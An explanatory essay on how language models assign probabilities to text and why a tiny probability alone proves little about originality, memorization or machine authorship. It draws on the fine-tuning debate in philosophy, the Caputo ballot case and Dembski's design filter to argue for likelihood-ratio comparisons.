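# Improbability as evidence that language-model text is original, memorized or machine-made

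## How a language model assigns a probability to a text

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given the beginning of a passage, it calculates the probability of each possible next piece. It can write whole essays by choosing a piece, adding it to the passage and repeating the calculation. The same calculation works on finished text, so anyone who can run the model can find the probability it assigns to a paragraph, regardless of who wrote it.

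People use such probabilities to argue that a model produced something original, that it copied a passage from its training data, or that a machine wrote the text. The probabilities they cite are often tiny, as they are for nearly every text longer than a few sentences under any model. A tiny probability is therefore little evidence for any of these claims unless one knows which distribution it came from and how probable the text would be under the alternatives.

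### Tokens and the product rule

Models handle text in tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *Context Collapse* (2026) gives "un", "der" and "stand" as typical fragments that a model can combine into rarer words. Developers fix the list of tokens before training. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) made their measurements with OLMo 2 1B, an open model with 100,278 tokens in its list. Its tokens average 4.79 characters in ordinary web text.

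At each position the model computes a next-token distribution, which assigns every token on the list a probability, and these probabilities add up to one. *Embers of autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) explains that after the words "I wrote a", a model should give "letter" or "book" a high probability and "waffle" or "the" a low one. The model learns these probabilities by training on a very large number of passages. It predicts the next token at every position, and the training program then adjusts the model's parameters so that the actual next token would get a higher probability another time.

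*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) describes how a language model turns scores into probabilities. The network gives each token a score, which can be any number. A function called softmax then raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, so that the values are all positive and add up to one. Because every token has a probability above zero, no sequence of tokens is impossible under the model's distribution.

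The probability of a whole text follows from the product rule:

P(text | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × P(token 3 | prompt, tokens 1 and 2) × …

Multiplying the probability of each token, given everything before it, yields the exact probability that the model's output begins with the text. *Priced Guidance* (2026) points out that finding the probability that the model writes exactly this text and then stops requires one more factor, the probability of the special token that marks the end. The result also depends heavily on the prompt. A prompt that contains a paragraph and an instruction to repeat it can bring the probability of that paragraph close to one.

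### Decoding policies

A decoding policy is the rule that picks each token from the model's next-token distribution. Full sampling draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Temperature is a constant that divides the scores before the softmax, so a value below one favors the leading tokens and a value above one makes the probabilities more even. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. Top-p sampling does the same with the smallest group of tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold p.

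Suppose, for illustration, that only four words could follow "I wrote a". The policies would turn the same model output into these probabilities (rounded):

| Next token | Full sampling | Greedy | Temperature 0.5 | Top-k, k = 2 | Top-p, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| book | 0.500 | 1 | 0.685 | 0.625 | 0.526 |
| letter | 0.300 | 0 | 0.247 | 0.375 | 0.316 |
| song | 0.150 | 0 | 0.062 | 0 | 0.158 |
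| waffle | 0.050 | 0 | 0.007 | 0 | 0 |

"I wrote a song" is an ordinary output under full sampling but an impossible one under top-k sampling with k = 2. For this reason, *BEAVER* (2025), a paper on verifying model behavior, treats the decoding policy as part of the definition of the effective distribution. The generation probability of a text is therefore the probability that a given model, with a given prompt and decoding policy, produces exactly that text.

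Full sampling is the only one of these policies whose outputs follow the model's own distribution exactly, but developers usually modify it. Aboulalaâ calculates that if implausible tokens have a combined probability of 3% at each step, a 500-token text will almost certainly contain at least one, and the model will then continue from that mistake. Aboulalaâ describes top-p, usually combined with a temperature setting, as the default in deployed chat systems. A text's probability under the raw distribution can therefore differ from its probability under the system that produced it.

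### Surprisal, entropy and perplexity

Products of hundreds of small numbers are awkward to handle, so researchers take logarithms. The surprisal of a token is minus the base-2 logarithm of its probability, in bits. A token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, one with probability 1/8 has 3 bits, and one with probability 1 has 0 bits. The surprisal of a text is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens. An ideal compression program built on the model would need as many bits to store a token as the token's surprisal, which is why Scheibner and colleagues speak of "code length".

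Entropy is the expected surprisal of the next token, the average over all possible tokens weighted by their probabilities. It is about 1.65 bits for the four words above under full sampling. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprisal per token of an actual text. An average of 3 bits gives a perplexity of 8, as if eight tokens had been equally likely at every step. Low perplexity means that the text was predictable to the scoring model.

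Entropy is a property of a source, whereas perplexity depends on both a text and the model that scores it. When the text comes from another source, its expected surprisal under the scoring model is called the cross-entropy, which is never lower than the source's entropy. In *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2025) use this inequality to show that, for a simplified pair of models A and B, a long text generated by A is likely to have a lower perplexity under A than under B. Scheibner and colleagues use the same inequality to treat a model's average surprisal on human writing as an upper limit on the entropy of that writing. Decades earlier, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had estimated the entropy of English at about 1 bit per character by having people guess the next character.

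Per-token averages can mislead when comparing models, because models split text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a paragraph into 200 tokens at an average of 3 bits each, and another splits it into 250 tokens at 2.4 bits each. The second average is lower, but both models give the paragraph a total of 600 bits and so the same probability. *Byte Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by dividing the total surprisal by the number of bytes in the text, which is the same for every model.

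The score of a fixed text also changes from one model to the next. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed using perplexity to compare developers' models and published OpenAI's own record. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed the data, which cover 13 models scored on the same set of OpenAI's code, held out of training. The code became more probable as perplexity fell, and the logarithm of perplexity has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

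### A paragraph of 200 tokens

A paragraph of 200 tokens with an average surprisal of 3 bits per token has a total surprisal of 600 bits, so its generation probability is 2⁻⁶⁰⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁸¹. No one could expect to see this exact paragraph again by running the model, however long they tried. Another paragraph of the same length and kind, on a different subject, would also have a total surprisal of roughly 600 bits, because the average surprisal of long samples settles near the entropy of their source. Practically every paragraph the model writes at that length and entropy is about this improbable, and the lottery objection is that the model had to produce one of them.

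Three bits per token is a realistic round figure for illustration. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) used the model Llama-3.3-70B to score 925 human-written stories from the online forum Reddit. The average was 2.56 nats (units based on natural logarithms) per token, or about 3.7 bits. At that rate, 200 tokens of such a story have a probability of about 10⁻²²². Children's stories scored lower and modern poetry higher.

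Alignment tuning, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, can greatly raise the probability a model assigns to its own outputs. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the effective number of choices a model has at each step before and after tuning. Tuning cut the number by a factor of 2 to 5 overall, and in some cases from 12 to 1.2 at the start of an answer. That extreme case is a drop from about 3.6 to about 0.26 bits per token. Even if a model stayed at 0.26 bits for 200 tokens, the probability of its exact output would be only about 10⁻¹⁶.

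### What a rival source adds

The paragraph's probability becomes informative once we can compare it with the probability under a second source. Call the first model A, and suppose that another model, B, averages 2.5 bits per token on the same 200 tokens. Its total is 500 bits, so the paragraph has probability 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ under B, compared with 2⁻⁶⁰⁰ under A. Both probabilities are tiny, but the paragraph is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, times more probable if B produced it than if A did.

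Statisticians call this number the likelihood ratio. Machine-learning researchers use "likelihood" loosely for the probability a model assigns to a text. Aboulalaâ, for instance, writes that a model "assigns likelihood to possible sequences". In statistics, the likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the observed evidence if that hypothesis is true. The number can be the same in both cases, but in machine learning the text varies, while in statistics the evidence is fixed and the hypothesis varies. Statistical likelihoods need not add up to one across hypotheses, and a single likelihood is informative only when compared with another. It is clearer to call the model's number a generation probability and keep "likelihood" for the statistical use.

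Bayes' theorem then says how far the evidence should move a belief:

P(B | text) / P(A | text) = [P(B) / P(A)] × [P(text | B) / P(text | A)]

The left side is the odds, after reading the text, that B wrote it rather than A. The first bracket is the odds before reading it, which may come from the base rate of such texts or from other evidence, and the second is the likelihood ratio. If the odds were a million to one against B beforehand, a likelihood ratio of 10³⁰ would make them 10²⁴ to one in its favor. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) adds that no finite ratio amounts to certainty. If both sources were possible beforehand, the text proves that B wrote it only if A could not have produced it.

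A ratio of 10³⁰ still deserves suspicion. It is the product of 200 small advantages, one per token, and errors in them multiply too. If A models its source slightly poorly, so that its surprisal is a tenth of a bit too high on every token, the total is off by 20 bits, a factor of about a million. An error of half a bit per token is enough to erase the ratio entirely. These errors do not cancel out when they share a cause, such as using a model trained on newspaper prose to score verse. More training data does not remove all of them, because, as Aboulalaâ notes, a given network generally cannot represent the true distribution of a language exactly.

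The likelihood ratio can mislead most when one model has to represent a varied group. Suppose A represents human writers and B a chatbot, and one human writer in a hundred has a style that makes this paragraph as probable as the chatbot does, 2⁻⁵⁰⁰. The human population as a whole then gives the paragraph a probability of at least 0.01 × 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, and the likelihood ratio drops from 10³⁰ to no more than 100. The ratio also doesn't account for sources other than A and B. A third source that averaged 2 bits per token would make the paragraph 10³⁰ times as probable as B does.

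### Three claims and their reference distributions

A reference distribution is the distribution under which someone calls a text probable or improbable. Claims that a text is original, memorized or machine-made each need a different reference distribution.

Originality is a claim about earlier writing, so an original text has to be improbable under a distribution that represents what people had already written. The generating model's own probability can't establish this, because 10⁻¹⁸¹ is ordinary for both its fresh paragraphs and its stale ones. Improbability relative to earlier writing is also not sufficient. A sequence of 200 tokens drawn with equal chances from OLMo 2's list of 100,278 would be gibberish, but it would also be very improbable as English prose. Under the uniform rule that generated it, each token carries 16.6 bits, and the whole sequence has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

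An unexpectedly high probability is evidence that a particular model memorized a particular training text. Mudireddy and colleagues ran an excerpt from *Alice in Wonderland* through Llama 3.1 8B and found that the entropy of the model's next-token distributions averaged 0.11 bits, and that the surprisal of Lewis Carroll's actual words was even lower. At a surprisal of 0.11 bits per token, a 200-token passage has a generation probability of about one in four million, compared with 10⁻¹⁸¹ for an ordinary passage of the same length at 3 bits per token. For a famous book, a gap of that size is hard to explain without memorization. In general, though, a high probability is evidence of memorization only if it exceeds what the passage's predictability would produce anyway. A numbered list that counts upward by ones has very low surprisal even under a model that was not trained on that list.

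The evidence for detection, the claim that a machine wrote a text, is the likelihood ratio between two reference distributions, one for machine sources and one for human ones. Schnell argues that neither distribution has a standard form. A schoolchild in an exam, a novelist on a fifteenth draft and a scientist writing in a second language do not sample from one common source, and a single model's output changes with its version, prompt and sampling settings. A detector therefore has to separate many human distributions from many machine ones. Low surprisal under one model is not enough to do this. If a paragraph averages 1 bit per token under Llama, Llama may have written it or memorized it, but it may also be a form letter that a clerk put together from stock phrases.

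## The lottery objection and what makes an outcome call for explanation

For decades, philosophers and scientists have argued about the lottery objection in cosmology, where the improbable outcome is the universe itself. Their dispute produced a fairly exact account of when a small probability is evidence against chance, and the same account applies to text.

### The fine-tuning argument

Physical theories contain constants, such as the strength of gravity, that physicists have to measure because the theories do not predict their values. A universe also has starting conditions, such as the early expansion speed, which Bostrom (2002) discusses in *Fine-Tuning in Cosmology*. A slightly faster expansion would have left only a thinning gas of hydrogen without galaxies, and a slightly slower one would have ended in collapse before life could begin. Several other values also appear to be "fine-tuned",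 meaning that intelligent life is possible only if they fall within a very narrow range.

Some philosophers infer that these values did not arise by chance alone. Fumagalli (2025), in *The Universe's Fine-Tuning Does Call for Explanation*, lays out the argument in steps, which in plainer words are:

- **P1.** The universe is fine-tuned for intelligent life.
- **P2.** Fine-tuning is much more probable if something other than pure chance accounts for the constants than if pure chance does.
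- **P3.** If P1 and P2 are true, we should accept that something other than pure chance accounts for the constants.
- **Conclusion.** We should accept that something other than pure chance accounts for the constants.

Candidates for "something other than pure chance" include a designer, an undiscovered physical law and a multiverse (a vast collection of universes with different constants).

The lottery objection is that the physical constants had to take some values, and every exact setting is improbable, so the improbability of the actual setting is not evidence of anything. Bostrom quotes the paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould, who granted that any complex historical outcome is absurdly unlikely, but said "something has to happen". The philosopher Peter van Inwagen, an opponent of the objection, illustrated it with a machine whose dials must have some setting, where any one setting is as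 unlikely as any other.

A critic who raises this objection can accept P1 and agree that fine-tuning is very improbable under chance. The objection targets P3, the step from improbability to a need for explanation. But P3 also requires the comparison in P2, and pointing out that something had to happen does not affect that comparison. If the argument relied on the small number alone, the objection would defeat it, because every possible universe would then need an explanation, even one that contained only random radiation. To defeat the argument as it stands, the critic also has to attack P2.

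P3 is too strong in another way, because a hypothesis can make an outcome certain and still be implausible. Fumagalli gives the example of a die that lands on six ten times in a row. An invisible magician who chose that result would explain it perfectly, but that is no reason to believe in the magician. The likelihood ratio in P2 has to be multiplied by the prior odds, as in Bayes' theorem.

Van Inwagen answered the objection with a story, which Bostrom retells. You must draw one of 1,048,576 straws of different lengths, and you will die instantly unless you draw the shortest. You draw the shortest. Van Inwagen thinks the only reasonable conclusion is that an unknown benefactor rigged the draw, even though you had to draw some straw and the 256,057th-shortest was exactly as improbable. Bostrom agrees, provided that rigging was not too implausible beforehand and that there was only one such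 draw.

In Fumagalli's version of the story, a monkey types 5,020 letters and reproduces the first canto of Dante's *Inferno* without a mistake. If the monkey is equally likely to hit each of 26 keys, the probability of this is about 10⁻⁷¹⁰³, the same as for any other string of that length. Unlike most meaningless strings, however, the canto is far more probable under some plausible hypotheses, such as human manipulation, than under random typing.

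### Horwich's account of surprise

The philosopher Paul Horwich had already proposed a general rule of this kind in *Probability and Evidence* (1982). Let E be the observation, C the background beliefs that make E seem improbable, and K a rival view of the circumstances. In Bostrom's summary, E is surprising if four conditions hold:

1. P(E) is close to zero.
2. P(C | E) is much lower than P(C), so that E casts serious doubt on the background beliefs.
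3. P(E | K) is close to one.
4. P(K) is small, but not too small.

Baras (2019), in *Why Do Certain States Of Affairs Call Out For Explanation?*, illustrates the account with two dice, each rolled ten times. One lands 1642346124 and the other 5555555555. If the dice are fair, each sequence has a probability of one in 60,466,176. The ten fives have an obvious rival hypothesis, that the die is loaded so that it always lands on five. If the odds against this were 10,000 to one before the rolls, the likelihood ratio of about 60 million makes them about 6,000 to one in favor afterward.

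One could also invent a rival explanation for 1642346124, such as a magician who controls the die and wanted exactly that sequence. But before the rolls, nobody had more reason to expect a magician who wanted this sequence than one who wanted any other. Suppose the odds are 10,000 to one against a magician being involved, and a magician is equally likely to want any of the 60 million possible sequences. The odds against a magician who wanted this sequence are then about 600 billion to one. Observing the sequence reduces those odds by a factor of 60 million, back to 10,000 to one, so the observer has learned nothing about whether a magician was involved.

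Goff's *The Lottery Fallacy, Fine-Tuning, and the Multiverse* compares an ordinary lottery win with a billion-to-one win by the partner of the person who picked the numbers. In a fair draw, the partner may be no less likely to win than anyone else. The partner's win is suspicious because collusion would make it much more likely, and nobody has to invent that hypothesis after seeing the result.

### What the critics leave standing

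*A Surprise for Horwich* (Harker 2012) argues that Horwich's definition misses important features of surprise. Baras uses the dice example to explain this objection, which George Schlesinger had made earlier. Suppose you establish beyond doubt that the die is fair and the rolls are independent, then roll it ten times and get a five every time. You have ruled out every rival hypothesis, so Horwich's conditions are not met, yet you would be at least as surprised as if you hadn't checked. Schlesinger also imagined a tornado that touches down in three places and destroys one house in each, where the three houses are the only buildings that one person owned. People find this astonishing although, or even because, they can think of no tidy explanation.

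Baras replies that these cases concern the feeling of surprise. If the die is certainly fair, you should conclude that the ten fives were a coincidence, however astonishing. In *What Makes Something Surprising?*, Baras and Na'aman argue that surprise is a fitting reaction to a fact that is both unexpected and significant to the person, so a fact can be surprising without calling for explanation, or call for explanation without being surprising. Harker's objection therefore counts against Horwich's conditions as a definition of surprise, but those conditions can still serve as a test of whether an observation is evidence against chance. Harker also concludes that defenders of the fine-tuning argument are not justified in treating our surprise at fine-tuning as significant. By the same reasoning, a reader's astonishment at a chatbot's poem is not evidence about how the chatbot produced it.

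Harker's own definition uses an expectation instead of a rival hypothesis. An outcome is surprising if it is improbable and contradicts something that was highly probable. Baras (2020), in *Calling for Explanation*, points out that every improbable outcome meets this definition, because it was highly probable that this exact outcome would not occur. To avoid the problem, Harker would have to count only expectations about kinds of outcome, such as the expectation that a long series of rolls will look disorderly. The definition would then resemble Schlesinger's proposal that a fact calls for explanation if it belongs to an improbable type, and both would depend on how one chooses the type.

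Baras has separate objections to Horwich. The four conditions combine the idea that E casts doubt on the background beliefs with the idea that some rival would make E highly probable. Either can be true without the other. For example, if P(C) is 0.9, P(E) is 0.001 and P(C | E) is 0.5, then E greatly reduces confidence in C, but the probability of E if C is false is still only 0.005.

Baras argues that "calls for explanation" does not just mean "casts doubt on our background beliefs". Philosophers who appeal to striking facts argue that we should doubt our background beliefs because those facts call for explanation. This argument would be circular if the two phrases meant the same thing.

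If any rival hypothesis counts, every sequence of rolls calls for explanation, since we can always imagine a magician who would produce it. Horwich's fourth condition excludes such rivals, but it can conflict with the requirement that E be improbable overall, because P(E) can never be smaller than P(K) × P(E | K). If P(K) is 0.01 and P(E) is 0.001, P(E | K) can be at most 0.1, which is not "close to one". Requiring E to be improbable given C, instead of improbable overall, fixes this. In the dice example, the ten fives have a probability of one in 60 million if the die is fair, but about one in 10,000 overall, almost entirely because the die might be loaded.

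Once repaired, Horwich's account adds nothing to Bayes' theorem. Baras gives an example in which P(K) and P(E) are both 0.01 and P(E | K) is 0.9. Observing E raises the probability of K from 0.01 to 0.9, and the calculation doesn't use surprise. Baras counts this against the account because philosophers wanted a reason to believe that a striking fact has some explanation, independent of the evidence for any particular one. But someone who accuses a model of copying a book has already named an explanation, so comparing that explanation with its rivals is enough. Bostrom recommends dropping talk of surprise and working out the probabilities of the competing hypotheses directly.

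This advice has a gap, because Bayes' theorem works only with hypotheses that someone has thought of and given a probability. A die that lands 3535353535 seems to need an explanation as much as one that lands on five ten times in a row, but no ordinary way of loading a die would produce the alternation. Baras allows that we may sometimes doubt the background beliefs because we reasonably expect to find a better hypothesis. One can reserve some probability for unknown mechanisms that favor simple patterns, though how much is a matter of judgment.

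### A stronger form of the objection

Bradley (2001), in *The fine-tuning argument*, aimed to state the lottery objection more forcefully and defend it against the charge of fallacy. Bradley asks whether the conditions for life have any special significance when the many alternative sets of conditions were all equally improbable. This challenges P2. A defender of the fine-tuning argument has to explain why a hypothesis other than chance would favor life over the alternatives.

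Bostrom shows why an appeal to surprise cannot meet this demand. A universe containing only one particular pattern of electromagnetic radiation would satisfy Horwich's conditions for surprise as well as ours does, if we simply assume that some rival hypothesis makes it probable and that observing it would cast doubt on chance. The defender must explain why we should make these assumptions about a universe with life but not about the one with radiation. Answering that only life is surprising would be circular.

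One answer is that life is valuable. Fumagalli argues that the presence of beings who can explore the cosmos and make moral decisions sets some universes apart, and that this standard isn't biased toward humans in particular. Goff proposes that considerations of value may have helped fix the constants, in which case a universe with life would not be very surprising. Critics reply that we are only flattering ourselves. The philosopher John Earman joked about mud worms who marvel that mud conducts heat at exactly the rate they need to survive.

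It is also hard to know what a designer would do. Donahue's *Divine psychology and cosmic fine-tuning* examines the objection that we cannot assess the probability that God would design a fine-tuned universe. If this is right, the design hypothesis's side of the likelihood ratio is missing. Some critics also dispute the other side, arguing that the constants could take infinitely many values, so probability cannot be spread evenly over them. Fumagalli answers that physical theory gives defensible limits to their range. The stronger objection remains serious in cosmology because both probabilities in P2 are so hard to justify.

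Text is an easier case. A language model supplies an explicit distribution over outputs, and researchers can rerun it to see how often a given result occurs. They can also compare models that did and did not see a given document. The likelihood ratio may still be wrong, as with any imperfect model of human writing, but people can estimate and check it.

Erik Carlson and Erik Olsson argued that the universe also differs from a lottery because nobody could have named life as the special outcome before life existed. Bostrom answers with a thought experiment in which a machine in an otherwise lifeless universe draws one straw and wakes an unconscious person only if the straw is the shortest. The person could not have named the winning straw in advance, but Bostrom is inclined to think that she may still find the draw surprising when she wakes. With text, an investigator can often choose the pattern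 before seeing the output, which makes the test much cleaner.

### Repeated draws

A striking outcome may also be the result of many attempts. The philosopher Roger White analyzed this possibility in an argument about the multiverse, which Bostrom sets out in detail. Suppose there are n equally probable configurations for a universe, only one of which permits life, and suppose that m universes exist, each with an independently drawn configuration. Then:

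P(at least one universe permits life) = 1 − (1 − 1/n)ᵐ

P(this universe permits life) = 1/n

The probability that some universe is fine-tuned approaches one as the number of universes grows, while the probability that ours is fine-tuned stays the same. White therefore concluded that the fine-tuning of our universe is no evidence for a multiverse. Ian Hacking had earlier made a similar point about a gambler who walks into a room, sees a double six and infers that the dice have been rolling for some time. The chance of at least one double six in 25 rolls is about 51%, but the roll the gambler saw had a one in 36 chance of being a double six, however many rolls came before it.

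Hacking's critics changed his example so that the gambler has to wait outside until someone rolls a double six. Seeing a double six is then evidence of many rolls, because the gambler would probably not have been let in after only one roll. Bostrom holds that observers of a universe are in a similar position, since nobody observes the universes without life, and concludes that White's argument fails. Goff sides with White. In his example, you learn that the doctor who arranged your conception rolled twenty dice and would fertilize the egg only if all of them landed on six. Goff denies that this is evidence that the doctor did the same for other patients, but accepts that it would be evidence of repeated rolls for your own egg. The two sides disagree about which of these cases resembles our situation.

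Suppose a user generates fifty poems from the same chatbot prompt and posts the best one. If each poem independently has a 2% chance of being good enough to impress readers, the chance of getting at least one that good is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Generating more poems doesn't raise the chance for any single poem, but it makes it likely that the user will have an impressive one to post.

This greatly weakens the poem as evidence that the model is unusually good. A better model might impress readers with 40% of its poems. If each model wrote one poem and posted it without selection, the better model would be 20 times as likely to impress readers. If each wrote fifty, the better model would almost certainly produce at least one impressive poem and the ordinary model would have a 64% chance, so the likelihood ratio falls to about 1.6. A reader who does not know about the forty-nine discarded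 poems will overestimate the strength of the evidence more than tenfold.

However, the posted poem is some evidence that the user made several attempts, just as the double six is evidence of several rolls for the gambler who waits outside. The strength of this selection effect depends on the decoding policy. Under greedy decoding, the same prompt gives the same poem every time, so the user has nothing to choose from. If the model samples from its full distribution instead, the text that readers see depends on both the model and the user's taste.

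Selection can explain only a limited amount of improbability. Making fifty attempts multiplies the probability of a given result by at most fifty, which reduces its surprisal by at most 5.6 bits. That is enough to account for a one-in-fifty poem, but it makes almost no difference to a particular 200-token passage with a surprisal of 600 bits.

### Two arguments about text

A sentence's improbability does not show that it is original, because dull sentences are very improbable too. Probably nobody had ever written "My cousin's dentist in Leeds closes at half past four on the second Tuesday in March", and there is nothing original about it.

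The lottery objection defeats the claim because the claim includes no hypothesis that makes this sentence more probable than its alternatives. Supposing that the model is original doesn't make the sentence more probable. An original model could have written any of an enormous number of sentences, so it gives each one a low probability, as an unoriginal model does. Without a reason to expect this sentence from the original model in particular, the likelihood ratio is about one, as it was for the magician and 1642346124. To repair the argument, one would have to identify a feature of the sentence and show that it is more common in original writing than in unoriginal writing.

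Suppose an output reproduces 200 tokens from page 40 of a novel. At 3 bits per token, a model that had not memorized them would produce this match with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁸¹. If a model that had memorized the page would reproduce it in one out of every thousand answers to the same prompt, the likelihood ratio in favor of memorization is more than 10¹⁷⁷. There was also reason to consider memorization before seeing the match, since models train on large numbers of books and sometimes reproduce them.

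The model had to write something, as a skeptic may point out, but almost anything else it could have written would have matched no existing book and given nobody a reason to suspect copying. A match with an existing text is probable if the model copied and almost impossible if it wrote independently. The argument does not depend on having picked page 40 in advance. Even if a match with any of ten trillion passages would have counted, each as improbable as this one, the chance of a match without copying would be below 10⁻¹⁶⁷.

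The evidence against coincidence is overwhelming, but coincidence is not the only alternative to memorization. The user may have pasted the page into the prompt, or the chatbot may have found it with a search tool. Page 40 may quote a psalm that the model learned from another book. These explanations would also make the match probable, so a test of verbatim output has to rule them out separately. The figure of 3 bits per token assumes ordinary prose and would be too high for a numbered list or a standard legal notice.

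## Choosing the pattern that an output is tested against

The argument about page 40 relied on a match with an existing book, a pattern that coincidence would almost never produce. But every text fits some equally improbable pattern if the investigator can choose the pattern after reading the text. In the extreme case, the pattern is "this exact text", whose probability is the text's generation probability. A specification is the pattern, or set of outcomes, whose total probability someone tests. The specification problem is how to decide which patterns can count as evidence against chance.

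### An acrostic

Suppose a chatbot writes a twelve-line poem, and a reader notices that the first letters of the lines spell "Rosalind Kerr". If each line were equally likely to begin with any of the 26 letters, the probability of this name would be 26⁻¹², or about 10⁻¹⁷.

However, the reader did not set out to look for Rosalind Kerr. Another name, a short phrase, or a name spelled by the last letters of the lines would have been just as striking. Suppose the reader might have noticed any of a million patterns, each as improbable as this one. The probability that at least one of them appears is at most the sum of their probabilities, which is about 10⁻¹¹. Statisticians call this a Bonferroni correction, and it holds even if the patterns overlap.

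The figure of a million is a guess, because nobody keeps a list of every pattern that would have caught their eye. It would have to be billions of times too low for coincidence to be a plausible explanation for this one poem. The assumption about letters matters more, because English lines begin with T or A much more often than with Z. If every letter in the name began one line in ten, the probability would be 10⁻¹² before the correction. If the other patterns were equally common, the probability would be 10⁻⁶ after the correction, and a billion chatbot poems would contain about a thousand accidental acrostics.

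These figures also assume that nobody arranged the letters. If the prompt requested an acrostic on Rosalind Kerr, a capable model would usually write one, and the pattern shows only that it followed the instruction. If the prompt asked for a birthday poem for Rosalind Kerr without mentioning an acrostic, the pattern would be less likely, but still much more likely than if the initials were random, because people often write acrostics for birthdays.

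### Patterns that do not depend on the outcome

Gurevich and Passmore (2011), in *Impugning Randomness, Convincingly*, start from Cournot's principle that an event of very small probability is practically certain not to happen. The principle is false if taken literally, since such events happen all the time. They repair it by applying it only to a single run of an experiment and to an event specified before that run.

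In one of their examples, Alice keeps meeting her unstable ex-boyfriend Chris in restaurants and suspects that he is stalking her. The meetings so far prove little, because the two used to live together and may like the same places. Her partner Bob suggests an experiment. On each of the next ten nights, the couple will randomly choose a restaurant they have not yet tried from at least 100 nearby. Chris turns up on five of the ten nights. If he had picked one of 100 restaurants at random each night, the probability of at least five meetings would be about one in 40 million.

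Developers can do something similar with text by planting a watermark, a statistical pattern that they choose before the model writes anything. But often the text already exists when someone becomes suspicious. Gurevich and Passmore also allow patterns described afterward, as long as the description is independent of the experiment's outcome. They compare two results of tossing a fair coin 41 times. One is a disorderly mix of heads and tails, and the other is 40 heads followed by a tail. Both have a probability of 2⁻⁴¹, but only the second would make people suspect cheating, because its description is so simple that someone could naturally have written it down beforehand.

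### The Caputo ballots

A real case closely resembles the second sequence of tosses. Nicholas Caputo, the Democratic clerk of Essex County, New Jersey, drew lots to decide which party would have the top line on the ballot, which people considered an advantage. In August 1984 the Democrats won the draw, as they had in all but one of the previous 40, and Republicans sued.

Of the 2⁴¹ possible sequences of 41 draws, one has the Democrats first every time and 41 have them first all but once. If the draws were fair, the probability of at least 40 Democratic wins would therefore be 42 × 2⁻⁴¹, or about one in 52 billion. Counting equally lopsided results for the Republicans would only double it, and there was reason not to count them because Caputo's party membership was known independently of the results.

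The choice of period affects the probability more. According to the Supreme Court of New Jersey's opinion in *Mochary v. Caputo* (1985), Caputo's side preferred to count only the draws from 1968 to 1984, leaving out three years in which deputies had drawn the lots. The Democrats won all 14 remaining draws. If the draws were fair, the probability of this is one in 16,384, which is about three million times the other figure but still low enough to arouse suspicion.

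The court wrote that "few persons of reason will accept the explanation of blind chance", but it did not find that Caputo had cheated. The trial court had found no evidence of fraud, the election was over, and the Supreme Court agreed that the draw should stand. It recommended safeguards for future draws, such as assembling the capsules containing the party names in clear view of witnesses, but did not order them. Justice Clifford, who would have made the safeguards compulsory, wrote that the evidence pointed to the system and not to Caputo, who had not conducted all 41 draws himself. The improbability was strong evidence against a fair draw, but it was not evidence of who or what had made the draw unfair.

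### Dembski's explanatory filter

The mathematician and philosopher William Dembski used the Caputo case as a main example in *The Design Inference* (1998). Dembski is a leading figure in the intelligent-design movement, which holds that an intelligent cause explains certain features of living things better than natural selection does. Biologists overwhelmingly reject this view. Dembski intended his method to support intelligent design, but he also applied the method to rigged ballots and plagiarism, where everyone agrees that some outcomes are deliberate.

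Dembski calls the method the explanatory filter. Fitelson, Stephens and Sober, in *How Not to Detect Design* (1999), set it out in five steps:

1. Assume that the event has exactly one of three explanations, which are regularity, chance and design.
2. Consider them in that order, from the simplest to the least simple, and stop at the first acceptable one.
3. If the event has a high probability, accept regularity. Otherwise reject it.
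4. If the event is specified and has a sufficiently low probability under the chance hypothesis, reject chance. Otherwise accept chance.
5. If you have rejected both regularity and chance, accept design.

In the Caputo case, Dembski rejects regularity because Caputo probably did not use a biased procedure innocently. He then rejects chance because the pattern "at least 40 Democrats" is too improbable, and infers design. An event is specified if the investigator can formulate a pattern that covers it, using background knowledge that would not change the event's probability if the chance hypothesis were true.

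Dembski also gives a threshold that is meant to be low enough for any situation. There are about 10⁸⁰ particles in the universe, each can change state at most 10⁴⁵ times per second, and Dembski allows 10²⁵ seconds. Dembski takes the product, 10¹⁵⁰, as the upper limit on how many times events could be specified. If a specified event's probability of happening by chance is below half of 10⁻¹⁵⁰, Dembski concludes that chance did not produce it.

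Almost any page of prose is improbable enough to meet this bound. A text of 167 tokens at 3 bits per token has a total surprisal of 501 bits, so its generation probability is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁵¹. A dull paragraph passes the probability test as easily as a brilliant one or one copied from a book, so only the specification can separate suspicious texts from ordinary ones.

The bound makes sense as an extreme Bonferroni correction. If people named 10¹⁵⁰ patterns without looking at the outcome, and each had a probability below half of 10⁻¹⁵⁰, the chance that any of them would occur would be less than one half. The argument fails for patterns that people take from the outcome. As Fitelson and colleagues point out, a limit on how many events anyone can describe does not limit how improbable those events can be. Anyone who samples 167 tokens from a model and copies them down has described an event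 that happened by chance and had a probability of around 10⁻¹⁵¹.

### What the filter leaves out

The conditions for a specification do not solve this problem. Fitelson and colleagues note that an investigator could meet the requirement to formulate a pattern by listing every possible outcome, since one of them must be the actual one. A description that is true of all outcomes would also meet this requirement. That description has a probability of one, so it gives no reason to reject chance, but a list of exact outcomes always contains an improbable one that matches the actual outcome.

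Their main objection is that the filter uses the probability of the evidence under chance but not its probability under design. We would expect a clerk who favored the Democrats to put them first nearly every time, but we would not expect that from a fair draw. This comparison explains why the record is suspicious without a separate test for specification. In *Detecting design*, Frank likewise argues that comparing likelihoods explains people's suspicions better than specification does.

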